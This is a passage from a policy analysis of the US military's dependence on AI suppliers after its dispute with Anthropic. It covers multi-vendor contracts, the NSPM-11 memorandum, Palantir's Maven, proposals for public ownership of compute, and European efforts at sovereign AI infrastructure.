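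Michael now describes the change as an improvement. He says Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok much faster than both. But the department has apparently not managed without Anthropic entirely. In May it was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding unknown security flaws in software, despite the ban (SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026)). This weakens the argument that having several suppliers makes any one of them dispensable. The argument holds when their models are about equally good, but not when one developer is well ahead at something the military badly wants.

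### Eight companies and "any lawful use"

Michael told a conference in Washington that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would "never again" be so, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. In September he gave a second reason, that the lead in AI changes hands every month or so and a military tied to one developer is stuck if that developer falls behind. This reason would apply even if the department had never quarrelled with Anthropic.

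The new policy began with the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Accounts differ on whether seven or eight companies signed. On 1 May SiliconANGLE listed seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owned Grok after merging with xAI. Michael and the White House's *Fact Sheet* both count eight. The eighth is evidently Oracle, which *Pentagon Broadens AI Partnerships With Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Others* (Waters, 2026) named as a partner five days later.

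Only some of these eight companies offer a replacement for Claude. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX sell leading models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly because they own the clouds that models run on. Nvidia publishes open models but is much more important as a chip maker, and Reflection AI had not yet announced a product when it signed. Smaller companies also hope to become suppliers. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals and investors were suddenly calling defence AI startups.

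The agreements allow "lawful operational use", which gives the department the freedom that Anthropic had refused it. Nvidia agreed to add no usage policy or licence term beyond what US law and the Constitution require. OpenAI, which took Anthropic's place, first accepted the Pentagon's terms. It then hastily added limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under heavy pressure, much of it from inside the company. Those limits were part of what Anthropic had asked for. Developers compete for the same engineers and answer to the same public, so if one finds a Pentagon demand intolerable, others may refuse it as well.

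Contracts can't prevent lock-in if the system only works with one model. The open interfaces Hegseth ordered in his January strategy memorandum are meant to solve this with a *modular architecture*, in which one part can be replaced without rebuilding the rest. In a modular version of Maven, the maps, databases and user accounts would stay in place, and the software would send requests in a standard form to whichever model the department chose. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that the department is building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

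A standard interface makes it easier to connect a new model, but the department still has to check that the model does the job. Two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions, so testers have to repeat much of their work. Security officials also have to approve the new model. Progress has been slow even on the unclassified platform GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and offered no competing model until it added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026.

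The military now has more AI models to choose from, but more of its staff depend on one company's software, Maven, to reach them. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

Rand Waldron, a vice president at Oracle's cloud business, told Nextgov/FCW that defence officials "want to replace Anthropic with four model providers". He expects different models to suit different work, such as writing code, managing supplies or targeting. He may be right, but if the Pentagon uses one model for code and another for targeting, it still depends on one supplier for each. It is protected against losing a supplier only if it pays to keep a second model tested and ready for every important task.

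### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security system with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and the White House fact sheet names President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, which NSPM-11 replaces. Earlier administrations seem at most partly responsible. According to Anthropic, the department used Claude from March 2025, when Trump was already in office, though the BBC dates its classified work to 2024.

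Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". He did not ask them to find more than one source of chips.

The most ambitious clause concerns control after delivery. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can't do all of this. It can forbid a company to switch a system off and penalise it for doing so, but the company would still be able to. To remove that ability, the government has to keep the model on an air-gapped system run by its own staff, rather than use it as a service. Read literally, the clause would rule out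 many of the Pentagon's current arrangements, so officials will probably accept promises in most cases.

The clause also covers only systems already in service. A developer that declines to sell its next model does not disable the old one, which keeps working but becomes outdated. Yet the Washington court thought Anthropic was a risk because of future versions. The memorandum's only remedy for that problem is the use of other vendors.

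Agencies are to end their contracts with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including its work as a subcontractor. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Given the timing, that is surely the intention, although the memorandum never uses the words "any lawful use".

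An agency that can't do without such a company can grant itself a waiver for up to a year, for reasons including operational need and testing. Its head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. A year is a sensible limit, since removing Claude took seven months. But the waiver also implies that the government may be unable to punish a supplier it needs.

The memorandum's main provision on hardware is a roadmap to give every national security agency "adequate access to advanced computing resources". White House officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to write it, and Trump did not require them to publish it. The roadmap should include new high-security computing facilities and a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money. Trump did not specify who would own the facilities.

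### Assurance over systems the state cannot build

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, makes the best argument for this approach in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz. Nguyen begins by admitting that cloud companies built the computers, private laboratories built the models, and the United States is a very large customer for a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Since the government can't build the technology itself, it needs another way to trust what it buys.

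Nguyen calls the answer "assured intelligence". The government would use its position as a customer, offering suppliers large contracts and help with security, and threatening to terminate the contracts. It would bring in rivals quickly so that no supplier becomes a chokepoint. It would itself test systems before use, monitor them while they run and keep the ability to disconnect one that goes wrong. It would need its own evaluators, test range and computing power, because a standard is of little use without a means of verifying it. A state that can't build a frontier model may still be able to examine one, much as an aviation regulator can certify an aircraft it couldn't design.

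AI testing is less mature than the comparison with aviation suggests. Engineers know a great deal about why wings fail, but developers still can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and a model may pass every test and then fail in a situation that no tester thought of. Testing can show whether the military should rely on a system, but it can't make a company sell one, so the military also needs other suppliers or its own stocks if the system becomes unavailable.

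Nguyen also thinks NSPM-11 leaves open the hardest question from the Anthropic dispute. Trump forbids unlawful surveillance, but it is unclear whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what is unlawful. Nguyen wants Congress to settle it by statute. That would help the case for strict contracts, because a developer could more easily accept "any lawful use" if it trusted the law to set the limits. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other half of the piece, doubts that people trust this White House to carry out its own accountability rules. He also asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

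### Counting suppliers layer by layer

Even with several models, a single company may still be able to hold up the supply. Consider a hypothetical headquarters that uses ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini through Maven. In this example, OpenAI and SpaceX run their models on Nvidia accelerators, Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs, and TSMC makes both kinds of chip. The table shows how many companies at each layer could replace one another for this headquarters.

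| Layer | Suppliers in the example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Software that staff use | Palantir | 1 |
| Model | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX | 3 |
| Cloud | Some of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | 1 to 3 |
| Accelerator design | Google, Nvidia | 2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix | up to 3 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | 1 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | 1 |

The headquarters has three model suppliers but only one foundry. It has at most two accelerator designers, and only one if Google's secure sites also use Nvidia chips. If Google stopped supplying TPUs, the headquarters would also lose Gemini, unless Google could move the model to Nvidia's chips.

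An example with invented figures shows how much the shared layers matter. Suppose the headquarters needs a new model and new accelerators each year. Each developer has a 10% chance of dropping out in a given year, independently of the others, and there is a 2% chance that trouble at the foundry stops the supply of chips. With one developer, the chance that the headquarters fails to get what it needs is 1 − (0.9 × 0.98), or 11.8%. With three, the chance that they all drop out in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and the total risk falls to about 2.1%. With eight, the total is still 2.0%, because almost all the remaining risk is at the foundry.

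Michael is therefore right to insist on going from one developer to three, which is well worth the trouble, but going from three to eight adds very little. The benefit of adding developers is also smaller if they tend to refuse the same things, because they are then more likely to drop out together. OpenAI's added limits suggest they might.

Supporters of the policy can answer that the shared layers carry a different kind of risk. A developer can object to how the military uses its model, as one did, but a foundry has no usage policy, and chips already installed keep working if it stops deliveries. They can therefore argue that the Pentagon has fixed the problem it had. This argument is strong for the first few months of a crisis but weaker for a war that lasts years or destroys factories.

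Strict contracts also become less effective further down the supply chain. The Pentagon has a contract with OpenAI, which needs a cloud provider. The cloud provider needs accelerators from Nvidia, which needs TSMC to make them. Each company is bound mainly by its agreement with the next. The Pentagon can credibly threaten to drop one of three model developers, but if it dropped the only foundry, it would have no chips.

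## The case for public ownership of military computing

Even with several suppliers and strict contracts, armed forces rent most of their AI. Some critics want the state to own and run more of it, though none proposes nationalising Nvidia. Their proposals range from public control of battlefield data to entire public data centres, and differ enormously in cost.

### How the Pentagon came to rent its technology

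*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) treats the quarrel with Anthropic as a late episode in a longer history. During the Second World War, government planners allocated scarce materials, set prices and wages, and told industry on what terms to produce weapons. By the end of the 1970s, the government was handing the development of technology to companies, and it did so faster over the next two decades. It gave up much of its ability to build and maintain weapons and to manage their purchase. Officials expected commercial competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation.

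After the Cold War ended, defence budgets fell. Mullins (2026) recounts in *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* that in 1993 the defence secretary and his deputy invited industry leaders to dinner at the Pentagon and told them the budget would not support them all. The industry shrank to a handful of dominant firms, competition dwindled, and costs did not fall.

Toh and Mullins think the Pentagon is now repeating the mistake with AI. When Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, people argued about automated warfare but much less about whether a company should do this work at all. Palantir quickly took over the contract. Toh and Mullins also doubt that the military has freed itself from Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had said that the replacement of Anthropic's AI was complete and had not affected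 operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

The history is a good reason to doubt that today's competition among AI companies will last. It is a weaker argument for public ownership, because the wartime planners Toh and Mullins describe directed private industry. A government could do the same through orders and price controls, without taking ownership of anything new.

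### Who owns Maven

Toh and Mullins's main example is the Maven Smart System. They write that taxpayers paid for its development, but that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. In September 2025, for instance, the Marine Corps signed a contract with Palantir for a licence covering all Marines (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). More than 100,000 military personnel now use the system (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

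Palantir owns the software platform, but other parts of Maven have other owners. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the government, has been responsible for producing the models that spot objects in pictures, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The language models belong to their developers. As for the data, Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a contract for a "government owned, Palantir-operated data environment". Public money evidently paid to adapt Palantir's technology for war, but probably not for all of the underlying technology, since Maven seems to rely on analytics much like those Palantir sells to companies for managing supply chains (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, 2026).

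A government can own its data and still depend on the company that connects and organises it. In 2023 the Pentagon published its reasons for buying Maven software from Palantir without competition. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reports that one reason was that rival systems would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations". Palantir had just finished a $91.2 million contract on the same project, so the public had probably paid for the head start that ruled out its rivals. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data, and each new connection makes switching to another supplier more expensive.

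Policy has since moved further from public ownership. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the main Maven contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget. A former senior defence official said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that if Palantir made Maven the platform on which all other command systems run, "that would lock them in for a decade". By August agencies had been ordered by memo to find uses for Palantir's software, and the Pentagon had given the company up to $244 million in work without competition, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026).

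Open interfaces, the remedy that Hegseth ordered, may not be enough to undo this. In an article for War on the Rocks, the founder of a company that sells wargaming tools to the military argues that open interfaces settle how programs exchange data but still let the vendor choose the categories the data is sorted into. The vendor decides, for example, whether the system classifies a pickup truck with a gun on the back as a vehicle or as a weapon, and commanders then see the battle in those terms. The argument is sound, though the founder has an interest in defence contracts, which the article discloses.

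Ukraine offers a precedent for public software. Its forces accepted private data tools when Russia invaded in 2022 because they had none of their own, and then began developing a government battle-management platform called Delta, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If Ukraine could take this on during a war, the Pentagon should be able to afford to do the same.

### What the state would own

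Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its capacity "to develop, maintain, and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure", above all the data systems that models learn from and turn into intelligence. The government would still buy commercial technology. They admit that it would have to accept some inefficiency and pay upfront to train or hire the experts it needs.

Toh had asked for less in March. He and Ayoub urged the Pentagon to negotiate *data rights*, or contractual access to the information it needs to audit commercial systems. They also wanted a commission to study, among other things, whether models built only for the military would be safer. They cited an Army memo of September 2025 that found "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The system was a "black box", and the Army could not control what its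 users saw or did. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately.

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, go much further. They divide AI into four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. Under their proposal, the government would build more public data centres, run its own cloud in them, train models there on public data, and hire many AI specialists, while private companies continued to operate alongside it.

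| | Toh and Mullins | Sitaraman and Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public control of the systems that hold and process it | Public data, organised for training models |
| Staff | Experts in government who can build, maintain and oversee | Many more AI specialists on the government payroll |
| Models | Open to commercial purchase | Some government models beside private ones |
| Data centres | Open to commercial purchase | More public ones, with a public cloud |
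| Chips | Open to commercial purchase | Bought from companies that the state regulates |

Sitaraman and Pascal describe the markets for GPUs and lithography machines as monopolies or close to it. They would regulate chip makers much as governments have regulated railways and electricity companies, but they do not call for public chip factories. A neutrality rule would stop a chip maker from favouring some customers over others, and the state could also forbid it to own a cloud company or a model developer. The neutrality rule would let a public data centre buy accelerators on the same terms as Microsoft, but would not give it priority.

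Sitaraman and Pascal's first reason for public ownership is innovation. They note that federal programmes have produced major technological breakthroughs, and they expect public developers to work on national needs that companies neglect because they offer little profit. They also want the government to be independent of its suppliers, and cite Elon Musk's control of the satellite network Starlink during the war in Ukraine as an example of one person with power over a government's policy. They argue that a public system would help even when the government buys privately, because suppliers have to offer better terms to a customer they know could do the work itself. They also want public employees to be able to study dangerous models first-hand, since companies underinvest in safety. In another paper listed by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Joel Dodge argues that the executive branch could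 create a public cloud through the Defense Production Act, an existing law on industry and national defence.

Sitaraman directs the accelerator and Mullins works there, so their agreement is worth less than it would be from two unconnected groups.

### The nuclear laboratories' supercomputers

The United States already has publicly owned supercomputers for defence, at the laboratories that design and maintain its nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is adding two at Los Alamos in New Mexico. According to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which is building both, Mission will serve national security work and Vision will serve unclassified research. The NNSA announced its choice of HPE and Nvidia in October 2025 (NNSA 2025) and expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA 2026). Nvidia will probably be selling newer hardware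 by then.

These machines will be public in most of the ways that matter to Toh and Mullins. They will be on a government site under US law, and no cloud company can change the terms on which weapons scientists use them. But Nvidia is supplying the general-purpose processors, the accelerators and the network that links them. A public owner may therefore depend on Nvidia for more parts than a cloud company that designs some of its own chips does.

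The laboratory gets more than an ordinary customer would because its staff know what to ask for. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes a "rigorous codesign process" in which they worked with Nvidia on the processor. The laboratory's chief architect says they pressed for fast memory and support for complex programs, and that performance improved significantly. This account comes from the customer and the supplier, but it fits the claim that public expertise improves what the state can buy. The Energy Department also divides its orders among suppliers. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, announced two new supercomputers for the department a day before Nvidia announced its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

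The best reply to Sitaraman and Pascal also draws on the laboratories. It comes from Lockwood (2024), an engineer who moved from government supercomputing to the AI industry, in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He wrongly assumes that Sitaraman and Pascal want public chip-making as well, but he makes a good point about how the laboratories work. Contractors run them for the government (UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge, in Tennessee), and other contractors build the computers. In his view, decades of success show that the state can get what it needs without owning every layer. He thinks the Energy Department's AI plans might work because they rely on private partners, which is what Sitaraman and Pascal criticise about them.

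### Whether the state could afford it

No defence ministry could match the spending of the four largest American builders of data centres. In October 2026 Fortune, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, put this year's capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, a total of as much as $740 billion. The president's request for the main defence spending bill for fiscal 2027 is $1,072.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Matching the four companies would take up to 69% of that sum, which also has to pay for troops, ships and munitions. Nuclear weapons and military construction are funded in other bills, but including them would not change that share much.

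Sitaraman and Pascal answer that public AI would complement private industry, not replace it. They do not estimate its cost, but existing contracts suggest that a military needs only a tiny fraction of what the companies are building. The Pentagon's main cloud contract has a ceiling of $9 billion and runs for up to five years. At $1.8 billion a year, that is about 0.24% of the four companies' planned spending. When Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026, the department had awarded only about $1 billion of the $9 billion. The Energy Department's programme that includes Mission and Vision is worth $370 million, according to HPE (2025), or a little over four hours of the four companies' planned spending.

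These sums measure what the Pentagon has bought, which may be less than it needs. They leave out secret programmes and a separate cloud contract for the intelligence agencies, reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. An "AI-first" force will also use more computing power. But even ten times the annual spending on the Pentagon's own cloud contract would be $18 billion, or 1.7% of the defence request, which is a lot of money but an amount Congress could find.

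This reply works for running models but much less well for training them. The armed forces have far fewer users than a commercial chatbot, so they need far less compute to run a model. But training a model takes the same compute whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A government that wanted its own frontier model would have to build on the scale of xAI or OpenAI, and do so again for each new generation. Lockwood rightly calls this "really expensive, even by government standards". The cost objection is therefore a minor problem for Toh and Mullins, who mainly want data and expertise, but a serious one for Sitaraman and Pascal if they want public models to match the best private ones.

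Staff may be harder to find than money. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood replies that the government would have to pay some AI specialists more than the president earns, and that good engineers would still dislike the bureaucracy. Contractor-run laboratories are a more promising model than direct hiring because their staff are not civil servants, which avoids part of this problem. But such laboratories are a form of the outsourcing that Toh and Mullins want to reverse.

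Lockwood also worries that a public data centre could sit idle for weeks if Congress fails to pass a budget, which would be costly because accelerators lose value quickly. His worry is realistic, since the Senate committee notes that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely extends the previous year's funding.

### What a public owner would still have to buy

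Public ownership gives the most protection against a supplier whose product the military already uses. If the government owned Maven's software, or had the right to copy it and hand it to another firm, Palantir could not raise the licence fee or refuse to renew. If government staff ran the servers on a closed network, no cloud company could switch them off. The hypothetical headquarters with three model suppliers would no longer depend on Palantir as its only software supplier.

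If the government trained its own model, it would also no longer have to bargain with a developer over how it may use the model, as it did with Anthropic. Pentagon officials would count that as a benefit, but it would also mean that no outside developer could refuse a use. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight of public AI. Those safeguards would need to come first, because a public model could otherwise go into service long before Congress agreed on them.

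A public data centre that runs ChatGPT or Grok still needs a licence from the developer, and gets the next version only if the developer will sell it. The government could avoid this dependence by running a model whose developer has published the weights, since nobody can take back a file that the government has already copied. Sitaraman and Pascal set aside the debate about open models, although using one may be the cheapest way to get the independence they want. The drawback is that the government would have to do without a closed model even when it is the best available.

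Public ownership makes the least difference to the supply of chips. Los Alamos will need spare parts from HPE and Nvidia, and it will have to order Mission's successor from one of a few chip designers, which will most likely have TSMC make the chips. The risk at the foundry is the same whether the customer is Microsoft or the US government, because the accelerators in a public data centre would wear out just as fast as those in a private one if TSMC stopped deliveries.

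## The case for national control outside the United States

The Pentagon worries that a company might withhold something it needs. Armed forces outside the United States share that worry, and they also worry that the US government might order a company to do so. Buying from several suppliers does little to reduce this second risk, because the leading suppliers are nearly all American. If the German defence ministry buys from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, all three are subject to the US government, which makes it a risk common to all of them, as TSMC's factories are. Some governments therefore want compute under national control. Their purchases so far give them considerable control over where the machines are located and who runs them, but almost none over who makes them.

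### What European governments want

French officials make the argument most bluntly. In October 2026 the chief of defence staff said that the ability to master data would be at the heart of sovereignty, and that France could leave this to neither China nor the United States, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). French officials largely share Hegseth's premise that an army must not miss out on AI, but they disagree with American officials about whose AI a French army can count on. Sébastien Lecornu, when he was armed forces minister, said that the French army would either make its mark in defence AI now or fall behind. A speaker at a January 2025 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, endorsed the remark and said the ministry planned to spend more than €2 billion on defence AI by 2030.

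France has since designated defence AI an essential security interest. The armed forces ministry is to have complete control of it from design to deployment, according to *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, a notice on the website of AASSDN, an intelligence veterans' association. France is also developing its own command software, Arcadia, as an alternative to Palantir's Maven. The ministry showed it to the press on 29 September 2026 but does not expect to put it into service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson (2026), *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines*. More than 100,000 American personnel already use Maven, so choosing independence means that French units must wait at least another year. But the Pentagon's experience with Palantir suggests that a ministry that adopts a foreign system temporarily may find it very hard to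 leave.

The European Union is also seeking more control through civilian law. In June 2026 it unveiled a Technological Sovereignty Package to reduce its reliance on American technology companies, CIO Dive reported. The main proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would effectively stop non-European companies from running clouds for sensitive work, because American and Chinese laws apply to those countries' providers wherever they store the data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* For ordinary work, a provider could mostly qualify as "sovereign" by keeping the data in Europe. The act makes this compromise because no European company can yet offer commercial cloud services on the American scale. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the act may influence but won't determine what armies buy.

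Some of the pressure for stricter rules came from people who would profit from them. Before the Commission published its proposal, France and the heads of 25 European cloud companies wanted categorical restrictions, according to *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that opposes such restrictions. The cloud companies' interest calls for the same caution as Huang's interest in selling GPUs.

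Germany and Britain have been more willing to buy sovereign computing systems from American companies. Both have ordered Google's air-gapped cloud for their armed forces, reasoning that a foreign product is acceptable if the supplier cannot access it.

### Nvidia's programme for nations

Nvidia offers to supply the control that these governments want. Huang, who says that everybody needs AI and nobody needs atomic bombs, has been telling audiences since 2023 that every country should build its own. In July 2026 the company set out what a national programme should contain. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, lists five parts:

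1. Treat AI as an economic and security priority.
2. Build a workforce that can use it.
3. Train models on local data.
4. Support a domestic AI industry.
5. Create locally owned "AI factories", Nvidia's term for data centres designed to train and run AI.

A government that did all five would have locally run machines on its own soil, which a state telecoms company or a local cloud firm might own. Nvidia says such systems can be subject to local law alone. That may be true of the operator, but the supplier is American, and the US government controls exports of its best chips. None of the five parts covers manufacturing or finding a second source of accelerators, and Nvidia has little reason to recommend a second source.

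Tarre's examples are all civilian. France's economy ministry uses AI agents from ThinkDeep to process documents. According to Nvidia, they cut search times from two days to two minutes and saved €2 million for 10,000 employees, or €200 each. In India, the developer Sarvam offers models and voice agents in the country's 22 official languages, on domestic infrastructure that uses Nvidia GPUs. A state can evidently run useful AI at home on imported chips. A defence ministry also needs to know how long it could keep its AI running if the imports stopped, which these examples don't show.

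### What "sovereign" products change

In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI examined whether AI sovereignty products deliver what their sellers promise. They reviewed public information on five American companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. They relied mainly on the companies' own announcements and used press reports to fill gaps. They counted only projects in a company's sovereignty programme, so an Nvidia data centre counted only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory". By June 2026 they had found AI factories in 25 countries, and 18 projects in OpenAI's programme for national governments.

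An AI factory is a complete data centre in kit form. Nvidia supplies the design, chips, networking and software, and some buyers can have it running in 90 days. The usual partner is the national telecoms company. The Stanford group credits these projects with letting local developers use GPUs they previously had to wait for, often for the first time. But a country that builds everything on Nvidia's hardware and software would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to a rival such as AMD. Nvidia has its own reasons to seek government customers. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of the company's revenue, and the hyperscalers that have been its best customers are designing competing chips.

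OpenAI sells access to its models without promising ownership. A partner country can have ChatGPT adapted to its language and run in a local data centre, but it cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. The country also depends on OpenAI's business plans. For example, OpenAI decided on its own to shelve Stargate UK, a data centre project on which the British government had rested some of its hopes for sovereign AI.

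The cloud companies offer three grades of control. With *sovereignty controls*, the American company still owns and runs the data centre, while software keeps the data in the country. Microsoft lets customers hold the encryption keys, so that it can't read what they store. With a *partner-operated cloud*, a local company runs the American technology. In France, a company controlled by the defence manufacturer Thales runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini runs one built on Microsoft's. In AWS's European variant, AWS keeps ownership through German subsidiaries, but only EU residents operate the cloud. With an *air-gapped cloud*, local staff with security clearances manage the whole system.

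Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies that sell them. For a buyer unhappy with one of the five, the most realistic alternative is usually another American company. Buying from smaller local firms doesn't remove the dependence either. Sovereign Australia AI, which promises Australian models in Australian data centres, relies on Nvidia's chips, and most developers of national language models start from an American model with published weights. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty as something companies now package and sell.

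The Stanford group's evidence supports their conclusion, but it is thinnest for air-gapped clouds, which matter most to defence. Many of those contracts are secret, so the group did not map them systematically. They name a few examples, including AWS's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies, and mention doubts about how isolated such systems are. A ministry that holds a full working copy of the software and runs it with its own staff has surely reduced its dependence more than a bank whose data merely stays in Frankfurt.

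A loose definition of sovereignty is also easy to meet. Meinhardt and colleagues define sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI within a range of interdependent arrangements. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Brookings, 2026) likewise defines it as "a spectrum of strategies". Both definitions are realistic, since no country except perhaps the United States or China could hope to supply itself. But nearly every product falls somewhere on a spectrum, so sellers can present almost anything as sovereign to some degree. Buyers can learn more by asking separately about a product's location, governing law, operation, ownership and manufacture.

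### Counting compute by place, owner and chip

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. It draws on the customer websites of nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. The providers sell capacity by "region", meaning a cluster of large, connected data centres. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 regions had accelerators. Those 132 were spread over 33 countries. In 24 of the countries the hardware was good enough to train models, and in the other nine it was suitable only for running them.

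The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* counts the same regions by owner. Comparing the two counts shows how much the result depends on what is counted.

| Cloud regions with accelerators | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| Belonging to its companies | 87 | 39 | 6 | none in the sample |

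The EU has 27 AI regions, slightly more than the United States. European companies own only six AI regions in total, so foreign companies own at least 21 of those in the EU. Most of the accelerators come from Nvidia, whichever company owns the building. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI regions at home that their own companies run, and most of those European countries would not qualify if they also had to supply the chips.

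The census is a limited guide to military computing because it covers only public clouds, which leaves out military machines and small national providers, and because it counts huge and modest regions equally. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) accounts for size by weighting 775 data centre projects outside the United States by the money invested in them. American companies operate projects that account for 48% of that investment, compared with 66% of the regions in the census.

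Even the projects that governments set up to escape dependence on foreign suppliers often use American hardware. According to the Center for a New American Security's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the sovereign AI infrastructure projects the center tracks. American companies are also involved in most of the projects at nearly every layer, including servers and cloud software. A government that rejects Nvidia is therefore likely to use AMD, Intel or Cerebras, which are also American.

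Governments may be overlooking much of this. Liu and Turobov checked 117 policy documents from around the world for mentions of the 137 elements in their Cambridge supply chain map. About a third of the mentions were of four elements: public investment, standards bodies, rules about where data is kept, and national datasets. A third of the elements were never mentioned. Policymakers tend to name the finished product and miss the materials, packaging and networking hardware it needs, so a defence ministry can have good rules about where its data is kept without knowing who could replace a failed network switch.

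### What France, Germany and Britain got

France's classified supercomputer, Asgard, is the most thorough European attempt at national control so far. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces ordered it from Orange, the French telecoms company, and HPE, the American company that is also building the Los Alamos machines. It is at Mont-Valérien, a hardened military site just outside Paris. The ministry and its AI agency, AMIAD, operate it, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025).

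Before Asgard was delivered, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, said in an interview with the French Ministry of the Armed Forces that his staff worked every day with masses of highly sensitive data but had no large machine that could process it at the "secret" level. Asgard lets them train and run models on data that cannot leave a secure building. France wanted to do this on its own premises "without legal or technical ambiguity", in the words of Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*.

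In 2025 the British Ministry of Defence and BWI, the state-owned company that runs the German armed forces' computers, each signed up for an existing product, Google's air-gapped cloud.

| Sense of control | Asgard (France) | Google's air-gapped cloud (Germany, Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Yes |
| Law | Mostly. The operator and Orange are French, but HPE is American | Partly. The customer is local, but Google is American |
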